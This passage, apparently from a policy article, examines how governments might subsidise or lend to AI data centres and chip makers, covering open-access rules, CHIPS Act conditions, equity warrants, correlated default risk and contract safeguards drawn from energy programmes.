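Michel, of the Cato Institute, would let that credit expire for everyone. This would be easier than Warren's approach because Congress wouldn't have to act and officials wouldn't have to judge which companies deserve help. But it would end the support most likely to bring new investment to the United States, while leaving the state tax breaks for data centres in place.

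A government that refuses to support AI companies now could still decide to rescue one later if its failure threatened banks or pension funds, and it would then have to negotiate in a hurry.

### Access for everyone else

In a commentary for Brookings, Tom Wheeler, a former head of America's telecommunications regulator, argues that if the public subsidises AI infrastructure, that infrastructure should be open to everyone on fair terms, without favouritism. When Congress subsidised the railways, it secured low rates for government freight and passengers in return, but farmers got no such protection.

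For example, a company that took a subsidy for a data centre could not charge a rival more than it charges its own AI division for the same chips, or always put that division first in the queue. This would matter to start-ups that rent computing from Microsoft or Google and also compete with them.

The rule would help competitors, but it wouldn't recover any money if a borrower defaulted. Fair prices also wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so a regulator might have to decide who waits during a shortage. Many large companies would build their data centres without a subsidy, so they could avoid the rule by declining one. The rule would work better for publicly owned computers, or for companies that need the support.

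An access rule is much easier to impose before the government pays. The railway regulator came 25 years after the first land grants, when the companies already had the land.

### Conditions in the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided about $53 billion for the semiconductor industry, attached conditions in advance. Companies could not spend the grants on dividends or on buying back their own shares. According to Mazzucato, recipients with projects of more than $150 million also had to share profits above a set threshold and submit childcare plans.

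The ban on spending grants on buybacks was weaker than it sounds, because a grant can free up a company's own money for them. Suppose a company has $12 billion and plans to spend $10 billion on a factory and $2 billion on buybacks. If it gets a $2 billion grant, it can spend the grant on the factory and raise its buybacks to $4 billion. The Act also favoured companies that promised to avoid buybacks more generally, and such a promise is harder to get around.

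Supporters of the "abundance" movement, which blames excessive rules for slow building, say such conditions hold back investment. Mazzucato agrees that too many conditions can stifle companies, but thinks the complaint is exaggerated. She would have added worker representatives on company boards and wage standards for more types of worker.

There is little evidence on whether the conditions worked. Some chip companies blamed delays on uncertainty about funding, and long negotiations over the conditions could have added to that uncertainty.

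The profit-sharing rule was never really tested at Intel. The company lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and in 2025 the government gave up its right to share profits. Other governments could learn that a condition does little good if a later administration can trade it away. Each condition also burdens the company, which makes the support less attractive unless the government offers more of it. A government that wants factories built quickly should impose only the few conditions it cares about most.

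### How one success can pay for three defaults

In the earlier example of ten $100 million loans, the government earned $10 million on each repaid loan, lost $50 million on each default and broke even at about 1.7 defaults.

Now suppose each borrower also gives the government a warrant to buy $10 million of its shares at today's price. If one company's shares rise twentyfold, the government can buy $200 million of shares for $10 million, a gain of $190 million. Each default costs $60 million compared with a loan that survives, so this one success pays for about three more defaults. If the other warrants turn out to be worthless, the results are:

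| Defaults | Loans only | Loans with one successful warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$100m | +$290m |
| 1 | +$40m | +$230m |
| 2 | −$20m | +$170m |
| 3 | −$80m | +$110m |
| 4 | −$140m | +$50m |
| 5 | −$200m | −$10m |

The portfolio now breaks even at about 4.8 defaults. But borrowers may want a lower interest rate in return for the warrants. If the lower rate cut the earnings on each surviving loan to $5 million, the portfolio would break even at about 4.4 defaults with one big success, but at less than one default without it.

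Companies that expect to do very well may also refuse the warrants and borrow elsewhere, leaving the government with the weaker borrowers. This is a serious problem if private money is plentiful. It matters less if the programme is for projects that can't find private lenders, which have the best claim to public support.

### Why AI loans could default together

These calculations use a fixed number of defaults, but the government's risk also depends on whether loans fail separately or together. Suppose each of the ten loans has a 10% chance of defaulting. On average, one will default and the government will make $40 million, before counting any warrants.

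If the loans are independent, there is a 26% chance of losing money and about a 1% chance of losing more than $80 million. If they all depend on demand for the same AI services, they could all survive or all default. The average result is still a gain of $40 million, but there is now a 10% chance of losing $500 million.

In practice the outcome would be worse, because ten failed data centres would be selling their chips at the same time. If this raised the loss on each loan from $50 million to $90 million, the government would lose $900 million in a slump and only break even on average. The warrants would be worthless when the government needed them, and it would probably also be collecting less tax from the AI industry.

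AI loans probably fall somewhere between these two extremes. Warren's letter describes OpenAI's commitments as a series of often circular deals with companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave. If OpenAI could not pay, several suppliers would lose a large customer at once. Share prices in the industry also move together. By early November 2026, shares in the chip companies Intel and Arm had fallen 60% from their June peaks and shares in Marvell had fallen 55%, according to Phillips. A fall in share prices is much less serious than a default, but the same drop in demand could cause both.

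Long-term contracts protected many of the Energy Department's loans, but they would protect AI loans less if the same few companies had signed most of the contracts. A lender could limit how much of its money depends on any one final customer. If it made ten loans to data centres that all serve OpenAI, OpenAI's failure to pay could put all ten at risk.

Sanders's fund has the same problem. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests a state's surplus revenue. Such a fund can spread its money across many industries, but one that held only AI shares would be very exposed to a slump.

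### What the energy cases suggest for the contracts

The failures in the energy programmes point to six ways of limiting losses, whether or not the government takes shares.

A volume cap would have prevented Spain's solar bill from growing to many times what the government had planned. For data centres, the cap should limit the tax a government gives up each year rather than the number of chips, because chips vary widely in price and power. If more companies apply than the budget allows, the government can hold an auction and support those that ask for the least, instead of those that apply first.

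Payments should also fall when costs do. Germany kept overpaying for new solar panels because their price was dropping faster than its tariff. In AI, payments could be tied to the market price of renting a chip. If a government had promised suppliers $8 an hour for H100 chips when that was the market price, it would have been paying almost four times the market price by December 2025. Rents rose again in 2026, so payments should be able to rise too.

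Paying for results avoids the problem with America's wind farm grants, which led to less electricity than the production credit did. For a public computing programme, governments could pay according to the hours researchers use instead of the number of chips bought. The amount of text a model produces would be a bad measure, because a company could earn money by generating text nobody reads.

Staged funding kept the loss on Abound Solar far below that on Solyndra. A government lending to AI projects could make its next payment only once a data centre has a grid connection and enough paying customers, and stop if the borrower misses a deadline. The stopping rule should be in the contract from the start, because a half-built project gains political defenders. The law professor Andrew Leahey, writing for Bloomberg Government, also wants companies to return money if promised jobs or local benefits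 don't appear.

Leahey's conditions cover jobs, energy use and local finances, but not whether AI systems are safe. Sanders comes closest to a safety condition by demanding that the public be able to slow AI down, although he would do this through ownership rather than by withholding payments.

Expiry dates stop a subsidy from continuing after an industry no longer needs it, but a sudden cut-off causes a rush to build before the deadline. Under the current chip-factory credit, the owner of a $10 billion factory loses $3.5 billion by starting construction a day late. If the credit instead fell by seven percentage points a year, missing a deadline would cost $700 million. The cuts should apply only to new projects, so that the government keeps its promises to existing ones. An expiry date also works only if Congress keeps to it, and Congress can easily change it, as the bill to extend this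 credit by five years shows.

Finally, published evaluations would help researchers estimate how many projects would have gone ahead without support, which they can't do from the Energy Department's loan records. If the government published every applicant's score, researchers could compare how much computing capacity applicants built after narrowly winning or narrowly missing out on support.

Leahey wants companies to publish impact assessments before construction and to disclose any state and local tax deals. Disclosure matters because subsidies can overlap. If Congress extended the chip-factory credit to data centres, a $10 billion project could get $3.5 billion from the federal government and up to $600 million from a state with a 6% sales tax. Both governments might then claim credit for the whole investment, although it could have gone ahead with only one subsidy or neither.
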